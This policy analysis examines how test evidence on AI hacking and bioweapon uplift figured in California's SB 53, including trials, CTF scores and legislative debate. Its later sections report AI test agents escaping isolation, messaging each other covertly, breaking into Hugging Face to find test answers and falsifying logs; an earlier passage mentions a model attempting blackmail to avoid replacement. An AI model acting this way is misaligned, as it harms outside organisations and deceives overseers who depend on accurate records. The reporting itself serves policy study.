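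Reactions to the precautions differed. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for applying the High rating without definitive evidence and held up its detailed system card as an example to others. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* stressed that such policies were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for frontier models. Both could be right, since the companies had been cautious but nothing required them to remain so.

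### Hacking scores in the system cards

All three companies gave their models CTF challenges. The table combines Anthropic's results for attacks on websites, encryption, running programs, compiled software and small networks. For Google, it gives results on the company's older challenge set and on a newer one built around the skills real attacks require.

| Model and test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
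|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, five kinds of challenge | 23 of 29 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, older collection | 74 of 76 | 11 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, older collection | 73 of 76 | 13 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, newer collection | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, newer collection | 6 of 8 | 17 of 28 | 4 of 12 |

Google's hard challenges are at the level of an experienced professional, and Anthropic's would take one person well over four hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved half of the hard challenges in the newer collection, which put it past Google's alert threshold for "uplift", the critical level at which a model cuts the cost of a major attack to a tenth or less. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its safeguards. It judged that the model had not reached the critical level, because it still struggled with many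 hard challenges. Cybersecurity experts made the same judgement about Deep Think after reviewing its scores and records of what it had done.

As in 2024, differing numbers of attempts make these results hard to compare. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge in the newer collection and gave earlier models 10 to 30. It counted a challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded. A model with a 5 percent chance on each attempt would solve a challenge about 40 percent of the time with 10 attempts and about 92 percent of the time with 50. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from extra attempts. The fall from six hard challenges to four is also misleading, because Google had made some of them more difficult in between. On the revised set, Deep Think did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

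The same caution applies to Cybench. In its main test, the best model of August 2024 solved 17.5 percent of 40 challenges with one attempt at each. Claude Opus 4 solved 22 of 39, or 56 percent, but with 30 attempts at each. Such a large rise probably reflects real progress, but the figures can't show how much.

Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking. Anthropic concluded that its models did not show "catastrophically risky" abilities, but noted that a Claude model had solved a network challenge without help for the first time. One of its main worries was that many small attacks could add up, since an average attack on a large company costs millions or tens of millions of dollars. SB 53 as enacted would probably not cover that scenario, because it requires the harm to come from a single incident.

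OpenAI's results showed less improvement. ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 on a new, harder set of more than 100 challenges, on which OpenAI had retested its older models for comparison. OpenAI also built a practice network resembling a small online shop's. No model could steal the shop's data, even with hints, unless OpenAI supplied part of the attack code. OpenAI rated the agent below High for hacking.

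AISI offered a more independent view of the trend. Before April 2025, it had seen no model finish one of its expert-level challenges. AISI and its US counterpart also tested Claude Opus 4 before release, but Anthropic's system card gives none of their findings.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build automated systems that find and repair software flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 42 teams had competed in the semifinal a year earlier and seven reached the final, where they had to search 54 million lines of code. Their systems combined language models with conventional tools for analysing software.

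The finalists found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in the code and repaired 43. On the day, the organisers counted 70 planted flaws, which gives 77 and 61 percent. DARPA later gave 86 and 68 percent, which match a total of 63, the number of challenges that ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* mentions. DARPA describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws that the teams found, but 43 of 54 would be 80 percent.

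DARPA reported that teams in the 2024 semifinal found 37 percent of the vulnerabilities and repaired 25 percent. The improvement is impressive, particularly because fewer teams took part in the final. But the total of 54 combines the finds of all seven systems, which overstates what any one of them could do, and the results do not show how much of the improvement came from better language models and how much from better engineering by the teams. A developer testing its model with a basic set of tools might miss abilities that specialists could bring out with a year of work.

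The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. According to CyberScoop, they repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. Finding a flaw is enough for an attacker, but a defender must also fix it. On average the teams submitted a repair in 45 minutes, much faster than organisations usually install one. The results were encouraging for defenders, but they also suggested that automated searches for flaws were becoming practical for anyone with enough skill to build such a system.

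### How the 2024 forecasts were doing

When the Legislature passed SB 53, it had a year of new results to compare with the forecasts made during the fight over SB 1047. Anthropic had estimated that serious misuse could occur in as little as one to three years, or between August 2025 and August 2027, and that period had only just begun. Criminals were already using Anthropic's models, but the company's system card did not describe abilities that could cause a catastrophe.

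Kevin Esvelt forecast that models could help someone cause a pandemic in two to five years, which meant August 2026 at the earliest. The models tested in 2025 still made the kind of misleading errors he had seen in 2024. Every participant in Anthropic's trial had critical failures, and OpenAI's experts found mistakes that could cause months of delay. Before Esvelt, Dario Amodei had forecast that models might supply every missing step of a biological attack between July 2025 and July 2026. That had not happened by July 2025. Google's Deep Think still did not get users through all the difficult steps.

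The 2025 tests provided a comparison of uplift across successive models, which neither side had in 2024. Using its updated marking scheme, Deloitte put uplift at 1.53 times for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 three months later. This comes closer than anything from 2024 to the "empirical trajectory analysis" that Newsom asked for in his veto message. But it covers only one company's models over three months, with small groups and written plans, and the scale may limit how much more uplift the tests can measure. If scores stop at 100 percent, a control group that scores 25 percent allows an uplift of at most four times.

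Google made the most specific new prediction about hacking. It thought that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro "in the next few months" might reach the company's critical level for hacking uplift. On 1 August, six weeks before the final votes on SB 53, it reported that Deep Think had not reached that level.

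## How did the evidence figure in the passage of SB 53?

The best test results of 2025 played almost no part in the Legislature's debate on SB 53. To illustrate the danger of weapons, committee staff cited the 2022 chemistry study and the 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, both older than SB 1047. In July they quoted 2025 system cards from Google and OpenAI to support a point about drafting, but dropped the quotations in September. By then most opponents had stopped arguing that the danger was imaginary and were disputing the bill's scope, costs and disclosure rules.

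### A bill that passed the Senate without opposition

Until July 2025, SB 53 contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) told members in its analysis for a hearing on 8 April that large models posed "significant risks to society", including the creation of CBRN weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. It described AI's "existential risks" as "well documented" but cited no source for this. Its only footnote was to a newspaper article about universities' lack of computing power.

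Nobody pressed the committee on the evidence, because no group had registered opposition in time. SB 53 also needed less evidence than SB 1047 because it required less of companies. It protected employees who warned the authorities or their managers about a "critical risk", the early name for catastrophic risk. The committee reasoned that outsiders know too little about what happens inside AI companies, and that employees might recognise dangers others would miss. That argument holds whether or not the danger turns out to be large.

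The committee approved the bill 13–0. The full Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025), almost three weeks before the governor's expert group published its final report.

### The July analysis

Wiener's July amendments required companies to publish safety protocols and test results, so the bill needed a stronger case. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised the evidence dilemma at the start of its analysis for the 16 July hearing. Its staff contrasted deepfakes, bias and privacy violations, which had already caused harm, with "more speculative" risks such as loss of human control and widespread harm by malicious actors.

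They were less careful about weapons. On biology they relied on the MIT exercise. They said chatbots could help untrained people make deadly weapons "at least in theory", but told members that the chatbots had produced "detailed protocols" for making pathogens. They did not mention the exercise's limits, such as its lack of a control group.

On chemistry, the staff reported that an altered drug-design program had generated 40,000 "potential chemical warfare agents" in six hours. They did not mention that nobody had made or tested the molecules. SB 53 would not have covered such a small program.

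The passage on hacking cited one page of the International AI Safety Report and gave no test results. The staff did not mention the controlled trials by RAND, OpenAI or Anthropic. They cited the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes Anthropic's trial, but only for a staged experiment in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Their evidence on loss of control was generally more recent than their evidence on weapons.

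The expert group had advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, and the staff tried to apply that advice. They argued that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could combine the information and guide the user in making "a previously unknown pathogen". An uplift study can test this kind of claim, but the staff gave no source for it. Anthropic's trial supported only the weaker claim that a model can help people write better plans, and OpenAI's warnings were about known threats, which are easier to make than new ones.

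Wiener overstated the evidence too. In his statement for the analysis, he wrote that the expert group had emphasised "the growing evidence" for risks such as AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. The group had written "unclear but growing evidence", which the bill's sponsors quoted correctly in the same document. He could have used the group's stronger sentence about CBRN weapons and novices, as his office did in September.

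### Where the 2025 results appeared

Near the end of the July analysis, the staff quoted two warnings from the expert group's report: Google's alert about Gemini 2.5 Pro and cyberattacks, and OpenAI's "on the cusp" statement about novices and biological threats.

The staff used these warnings to point out a gap in the bill rather than to show that the danger was close. Both companies had described their results in terms of thresholds, while the bill asked companies only about their tests and precautions. If a company reports that its model scored 60 percent on a test, readers cannot tell whether the company finds that alarming unless they also know its threshold. The staff added that outside experts could test models against the same thresholds to check what companies reported.

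Wiener agreed to require companies to disclose their thresholds, and the enacted law keeps that requirement. The two warnings therefore helped shape SB 53, even though the staff did not use them to show that the law was needed.

The bill returned to the committee in September because Wiener had amended it substantially on the Assembly floor. For the new hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reused its passages on biology and chemistry almost word for word. It dropped the section on the July amendments, which had included the Google and OpenAI warnings. The committee did not mention OpenAI's High ratings for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, or Google's CBRN alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Neither did the Senate's floor analysis or the Assembly's, which referred members to the committee's work for details (California Legislature, 2025).

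### The September hearing and the signing

Nobody cited a study of weapons or hacking at the short hearing on 11 September, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each. Adam Billen of Encode argued that the bill would hold companies to their existing safety promises, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action talked about CalCompute. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) thanked Wiener for his changes and referred members to CalChamber's letter.

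Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked about the worst scenario the bill could prevent. Wiener mentioned CBRN weapons and models that "make it easier to shut down the banking system or the electric grid", and said these concerns had come from the AI companies themselves. That was broadly true, but he didn't name a company or cite a result.

The bill no longer covered his second example, because the amendments of 5 September had removed assistance with cyberattacks from the definition of catastrophic risk. No member raised this, and the committee approved the bill 12–1.

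Newsom did not cite any test results either. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he relied on the expert group's report, which he called "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively". A year earlier he had refused to settle for a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis", but he did not say whether the report had supplied one. He described the group's work as an "empirical, science-based analysis", although it had only partly met his request. The evidence had grown somewhat since the veto, but the bill had changed far more.

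### Who still disputed the danger?

| Party | Position on SB 53 | View of the danger | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Support | Evidence "unclear but growing" | Turn voluntary promises into legal duties |
| Anthropic | Support | Real | Disclosure should be mandatory for all large developers |
| OpenAI | Not on the committee's lists | Did not make it the issue | Avoid duplicating federal and international rules |
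| Meta | Not on the committee's lists | Did not make it the issue | Called the signed law "a positive step" |
| CalChamber and allied trade groups | Opposed unless amended | Real, including from small models | Scope, penalties, security of disclosed information |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Largely hypothetical | Cost and vagueness |

Of the opponents whose letters the committee printed, only the Chamber of Progress still disputed the danger directly. In 2024 it had called SB 1047 "speculative fiction". In July 2025 it complained of "hypothetical scenarios that may not reflect real-world AI capabilities or threats" and argued that companies should address demonstrable harms instead. The group did not discuss any of that year's test results, and it objected to a $100 million computing-cost threshold that Wiener had already replaced. Senate staff still reprinted its letter for the final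 vote in September.

CalChamber now used the danger as an argument against the bill. It objected that SB 53 regulated companies by size and would miss "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models", citing DeepSeek as an example. CalChamber wanted the bill to focus on risk so that it would not "capture all big foundational models", and was not asking for stricter rules overall.

CalChamber also argued that the July definition ignored marginal risk, which was the opponents' best argument about evidence. Ordinary software can already "assist in a cyberattack", and people can cause great damage using computers and the internet. CalChamber asked Wiener to follow the expert group's standard and leave out public information and cyber threats. By September the definition excluded public information and no longer covered assistance with cyberattacks. The committee explained that Wiener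 had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

The concept of marginal risk therefore changed the law, although neither side had offered a measurement of it. The change to the cyberattack clause also fits poorly with the evidence the committee had quoted in July. Google had warned about a model that could "significantly assist" with major cyberattacks, and the September definition left out that kind of help.

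OpenAI focused on federal authority. In a letter to Newsom on 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, the company's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane (2025), asked California to count companies' participation in such frameworks as compliance with state law. PYMNTS quotes him as saying that the European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI intended to sign, already contained requirements "similar to many being contemplated in California". This overlap was a reason to avoid duplication, but it also suggests that OpenAI could have met California's requirements fairly easily. In its summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety".

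The final law partly accommodated OpenAI. For incident reporting, it allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept federal rules in place of California's if the federal rules are at least as strict, but it does not do the same for European rules.

Dixon asked Wiener why the large platforms had not taken a position, and he replied that he could not speak for them. After the signing, Meta called the law a "positive step," as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*.

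Investors were less visible than in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had both campaigned against SB 1047, but neither appears on the committee's September list of opponents. Andreessen Horowitz, at least, was still interested in AI regulation. *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* cites a New York Times report that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had pledged up to $200 million to two super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The Decoder describes the wider technology sector as wary of rules that might hurt American companies competing with China. Neither article reports any argument by investors about the test results.

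Anthropic had run the most informative uplift trial of the year, but it did not cite the trial when it endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred federal rules but that AI development would not pause until Washington agreed on them. It mainly argued that as models become more powerful, competition could tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure, and that a legal duty would remove that temptation. Anthropic also stood to benefit, because it already published a safety policy and detailed system cards. The law would require little change from it and would hold its competitors to a similar standard.

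### Asking companies for the missing evidence

The sponsors wrote that SB 53 aimed to address risks for which the evidence was unclear and to "gather more evidence about" them. Andreas Stuhlmüller, chief executive of the AI company Elicit, went further in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, predicting that the law would help provide "all the evidence we need" for policy decisions. At the September hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was more modest, accepting that bad actors would not identify themselves and saying that the question was whether the state knew about the risks that models pose.

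Under SB 53, a large developer that runs an uplift trial on a new model must explain in its framework the thresholds it uses to judge the result. It must publish a summary of the trial when it releases the model or, if it only uses the model internally, send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services. It must also report any critical safety incident that follows.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report to the Legislature every year on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The Department of Technology must review recent evidence each year and recommend whether the law should cover different models and developers. Legislators could then tighten or relax the rules. Assembly staff estimated that the emergency office's work might cost the state a few million dollars a year.

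How much legislators learn depends on what companies must disclose, and the September amendments reduced the required disclosures considerably. The table compares the enacted law with the version of the bill that Wiener and the committee agreed on in July.

| Subject | July agreement | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Specific detail, including how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | A description of the company's approach |
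| Test results at release | Results, why the evidence supports them, and the limits of the tests | Summaries of the assessments and results |
| Outside testers | Their access, time, independence and any restrictions on them | How far they were involved |
| Models used internally | Published assessments | Confidential summaries to the state |
| A model first reaching a danger threshold | Report to the Attorney General | No separate report |
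| Theft of model weights | Report every case | Report only if it leads to death or injury |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |

CalChamber had argued that detailed disclosure would help attackers, comparing it to a bank posting the locations of its security cameras online. This is a good reason to keep secret how a company protects its model weights, but a poor reason to withhold the number of people in a trial or how the company calculated their scores. Anthropic, which would have to make these disclosures, wanted the law to require "greater detail" about tests and said that sharing such information had strengthened its own work.

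The law also does not require any particular test, so a company that tests less has less to disclose. Its framework would have to describe its limited testing, which might embarrass the company, but it could still comply. Whether the law improves the evidence will depend partly on whether journalists, researchers and customers notice which companies have tested poorly.

### What happened to the audits

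The July agreement would have required an independent auditor to examine each large developer every year from 2030. The committee wanted this because companies would otherwise judge themselves, which it compared to students grading their own exams. Commenters on the expert group's draft had warned that few qualified auditors existed. The committee proposed waiting until 2030 so that the market for auditors could grow, and argued that a legal requirement would help create it.

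The auditor would have checked only whether a company had substantially followed its own protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too vague to judge. It would not have decided whether the company's tests were good or whether a model was safe. An auditor of Anthropic, for example, could have confirmed that the company ran an uplift trial as promised, but would not necessarily have questioned a scoring scale that made its upper threshold impossible to reach.

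The September amendments removed the audits. The committee listed this change first among those made to address opponents' concerns, but did not record who had asked for it. Billen told the hearing that the final amendments came from negotiations with stakeholders and the governor's administration. The committee noted that the audits had matched the expert group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

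Wiener also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee pointed out that this left outside auditors and red-teamers unprotected under the bill. Without required audits, they were among the few outsiders likely to know whether a company had described its tests honestly.

### Is disclosure enough?

*California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* criticizes the state for exchanging mandatory safety testing for "voluntary disclosure". Disclosure is not voluntary, because companies that fail to disclose can face penalties, but the criticism has a sound basis. A developer could report that its model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, explain why it is releasing the model anyway, and still comply with SB 53, provided its own framework allowed the release.

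The penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just large enough to face the full requirements. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation that caused harm would have been more than $10 million even for the cheapest model covered.

One reply is that SB 53 requires more than disclosure, because a large developer must also follow its own framework. If the framework promises certain safeguards before the release of a model above a threshold, releasing the model without them breaks the law. But each company writes its own promises and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less.

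Supporters can also argue that a duty to reduce risk requires deciding how much risk is too much. The tests of 2025 did not settle that, as Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds showed. SB 1047 would have left the question to developers, auditors and courts under a standard of reasonable care. Courts often apply that standard to uncertain dangers, so a duty was possible even with thin evidence, though companies would have found it harder to know in advance what the law required.

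A stronger bill than SB 53 might not have become law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. This helps explain why SB 53 succeeded, but it does not show that the law is adequate.

SB 53's requirements took effect on 1 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, in a plan covering cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. In August 2026, after a series of hacking incidents involving AI models, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked California to add rules to SB 53. The following month, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based" national safety regulation.

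## How well do test results predict real attacks?

The studies behind SB 1047 and SB 53 measured what a model could do, or help a person do, in a test. The bills were about mass deaths and enormous losses. Several things have to happen before the first leads to the second:

1. The model can help with an attack or carry out part of it.
2. The model's safeguards fail, or the attacker has a model without any.
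3. Someone tries.
4. The practical work succeeds, in a laboratory or on a real network.
5. Defenses fail, and the harm is large enough to count.

Uplift studies and CTF tests measure a model's ability. The safeguard tests in the 2025 system cards measure how often a model gives dangerous help despite its safeguards. On the other factors in real attacks, legislators in 2024 and 2025 had little evidence beyond the record of past attacks.

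### What a doubling is worth

A trial might show that a model doubles an attacker's chance of completing the technical work, but how much that should worry a legislator depends on numbers the trial does not measure. The numbers in the table below are all invented. Each case assumes that all the attackers get the model's help and that defenses stop half of the attacks that succeed technically.

| Invented case | Attempts per century | Technical success without and with the model | Successful attacks per century without and with the model | Added by the model |
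|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attempts, very hard task | 10 | 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.005 and 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Many attempts, very hard task | 1,000 | 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 |
| Many attempts, easier task | 1,000 | 5% and 10% | 25 and 50 | 25 |

The model adds one successful attack every 20,000 years in the top row and one every four years in the bottom row. An uplift study would measure the same doubling in both cases. For comparison, the terrorism database that RAND cited lists 36 biological attacks in 50 years, or 72 a century, and the median attack killed nobody.

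Safeguards reduce the added attacks in proportion to the share of attackers they keep from getting any help, so blocking help for nine out of ten would shrink the last column to a tenth. The number of attempts may also change. If an easier task led twice as many people to try, the total in the middle row would rise from the original 0.5 to 2 attacks per century. A trial cannot measure that effect because the researchers decide who takes part.

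Multiplying the probabilities of each step also assumes the steps are independent, and they probably aren't. The groups most likely to attempt a serious attack may already have skilled members, who would gain less from a chatbot's help with basic problems. But one model can help at several steps, and small gains compound. A 40 percent improvement at each of three steps multiplies the chance of finishing by about 2.7.

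Hacking differs from biology mainly in the number of attempts possible. A model can make thousands of hacking attempts at little cost, so even a low success rate produces some intrusions. Most intrusions do far less damage than either bill required, so causing enough damage is harder than breaking in.

### Novices in a laboratory

When the Legislature voted on SB 53, nobody had published a large trial of whether models help untrained people do laboratory work. Earlier studies had 10 or fewer participants or lasted only a short time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) filled part of that gap. Its experiment ended on 22 August 2025, three weeks before the final votes, but the results came out in February 2026.

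The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They assigned 76 at random to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using chatbots before the assignment.

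The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no instruction in biology. They had a goal but no procedure for each task, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The five tasks together resembled how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used is not known to cause disease. Before the experiment began, the researchers registered their main measure, which was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

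| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, among regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant by the usual standard. People with the models also successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

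Because so few people finished the central tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how low the success rates were. They estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI help lowered the chance of success. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the step.

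Both sides in the SB 1047 debate could cite this trial. Sceptics could point out that 95 percent of novices failed even with the best models of the day, with their filters off, in a laboratory that someone else had stocked. Those worried about the danger could reply that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and that most of the secondary results favoured the AI group. They might add that five novices completed the central tasks without AI. If an untrained person can sometimes do the work in eight weeks with search engines and videos, laboratory skill is a weaker barrier than many people assumed in 2024.

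The trial also tested predictions. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent with the internet and 40 percent with AI, while subject experts and practised forecasters expected 12 and 27 percent. Both groups overestimated how well novices would do and how much the models would help them. In 2025, OpenAI and Google had relied on similar expert judgements of how much their models would help an attacker. Those experts also considered other tasks, such as planning, so the trial does not prove them wrong. Its results are still a reason to give such predictions less weight than a trial with volunteers.

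More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which takes a lot of manual technique, and the models seem to have helped the AI group with it. This does not fit the argument, often made by people who doubted the danger, that a chatbot cannot teach manual technique. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials and the novices could not spot the errors. As the weeks passed, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet-only group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

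A computer-based study published the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found a much larger effect. Access to models raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a little over threefold. The exception was a test of long virology tasks, on which the internet-only group scored slightly higher, 58 percent to 53. Anthropic had given some weight to an apparently similar test when it decided how to release Claude Opus 4.

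The two studies suggest that written tests overstate what a novice gains in practice. Because the studies had different participants and tasks, the ratio of their results is not a reliable way to convert written scores into laboratory results.

Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A real attempt would be harder because it would also require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But participants could work only four hours a day for eight weeks, using models from mid-2025. Newer models and specialized biology tools make fewer of the mistakes that held the AI group back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three companies that made the models, helped fund the trial. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

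The trial's control group had no chatbots, so the comparison matches SB 53's exclusion for public information. The trial is less useful for judging whether a chatbot provides what the law calls "expert-level assistance". To measure that directly, researchers would need a third group of novices who could consult a human expert.

### Criminals and spies in 2025

Researchers can compare hacking tests with real attacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations.

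Kyla Guru, who manages cyber threat policy at Anthropic, later told California legislators that the model had done 80 to 90 percent of the work in the espionage campaign, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. That work had once required a team of experienced operators. Anthropic wrote in its November 2025 report that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded and that people still chose the targets and approved the main decisions.

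The tests published before these attacks gave only a partial warning. Claude Opus 4 solved 3 of 14 hard CTF challenges in May 2025, but that result did not rule out such models being useful to professionals. CTF scores measure the most difficult flaw a model can exploit, so they are a poor guide to how much routine work it can take over. In the espionage campaign, the attackers used tools that Guru described as ordinary and publicly available, but they worked faster and needed fewer people.

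Neither case came close to the harm threshold in either bill. If all 17 victims of the extortion had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 percent of SB 53's $1 billion threshold. SB 53 was not yet in force, and the attacks probably would not have counted as a model's own cyberattacks under it, because people directed them.

### Break-ins during the companies' own tests

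In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident", as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. The company had been testing the hacking skills of several models, including an unreleased research prototype. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

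According to the state's later complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test. The agents gained access to five customer datasets. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, an independent report by METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found that agents had also falsified parts of their activity logs.

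John Lindsay of OpenAI told legislators that three unusual conditions had combined: the improvised message channel, an exceptionally persistent unreleased model, and tests run with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had turned off the filters that protect its public products to learn what the models could do without them. The break-in is therefore little evidence of how well those filters work.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but an outside contractor had left the test connected, so the model had not broken out of a closed environment. The organisations had names very similar to those of the practice targets. By early September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case, and Meta had reported a break-in by one of its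 models.

Three cases in 141,000 logs is about one in 47,000. Most runs presumably had no route to a real system, so this rate does not measure how likely a model would be to attack one it could reach. Because the behavior was so rare, a developer that ran a few hundred tests could easily have seen none of it.

Earlier tests had shown that AI models were capable of such attacks. Guru told the legislators that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. But the models in Anthropic's three cases used very basic techniques, and one of them was not a frontier model, so high test scores were not necessary for a break-in.

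The tests had not measured whether a model would attack a real target that nobody had chosen. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the legislators that in every case "there was no attacker". Most arguments about SB 1047 had assumed that a malicious person would start the attack, although the bill also covered models acting on their own. In these cases the companies had asked the models to hack practice targets, which is quite different from a model deciding to do harm, but the outside organisations suffered real intrusions.

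Events that summer also weakened the reassurance that real targets are better defended than the practice machines in the earlier tests. In late July attackers broke into roughly 30 water systems in Minnesota in a single night. Guru knew of no AI involvement. She said people could reach the control equipment directly from the internet, and that the remedies were basics such as firewalls and passwords. California has more than 1,300 water districts, and Snow noted that some are very small. A small district may be no harder to attack than a CTF machine, even if a bank is.

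The same example makes marginal risk harder to estimate. If attackers can already enter such systems without AI, a model adds little to their chance of success at each one, but it may do more to increase the number they can attack.

| Event | Did a person direct the attack? | Reported outcome | Does it fit SB 53's cyberattack clause, leaving aside the amount of damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, reported August 2025 | Yes | Data stolen from at least 17 organisations | No |
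| Espionage, reported November 2025 | Yes, mainly at key decisions | About 30 organisations targeted, few breached | Probably not |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | Five customer datasets accessed | Probably |
| Three Anthropic cases, reported July 2026 | No | Unauthorised access to three organisations | Probably, except where the model was below the frontier threshold |

On any public account, none of the four did enough damage to meet SB 53's threshold.

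### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature gave the term four meanings, and the Hugging Face break-in has to match one of them:

- **Stolen or altered weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results. Nobody has reported either.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk becomes real. The damage was far too small.
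- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt.
- **Deception.** A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests that a developer designs to provoke such deception do not count.

The deception category comes closest to applying. The agents falsified their logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for deliberate tests of deception probably does not apply. The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to get the answers to an exercise. The state could reply that a catastrophe is possible in large part because hundreds of agents can hack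 an outside company while hiding their activity from the developer. The law does not define "materially increased", and no court has ruled on the question in this case.

Snow told legislators on 10 August that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold", before METR and Redwood published their findings on the agents' behavior later that month. In September a spokesperson for Snow's office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true of the law as a whole, but it does not settle whether this incident was a case of deception.

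The requirement of actual harm in two of the other categories came partly from the bill's last amendments. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes made for opponents, which included narrowing some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This fits badly with a law meant to produce early evidence, because a break-in that injures nobody can reveal as much about a model as one that does, and the state could act on it sooner.

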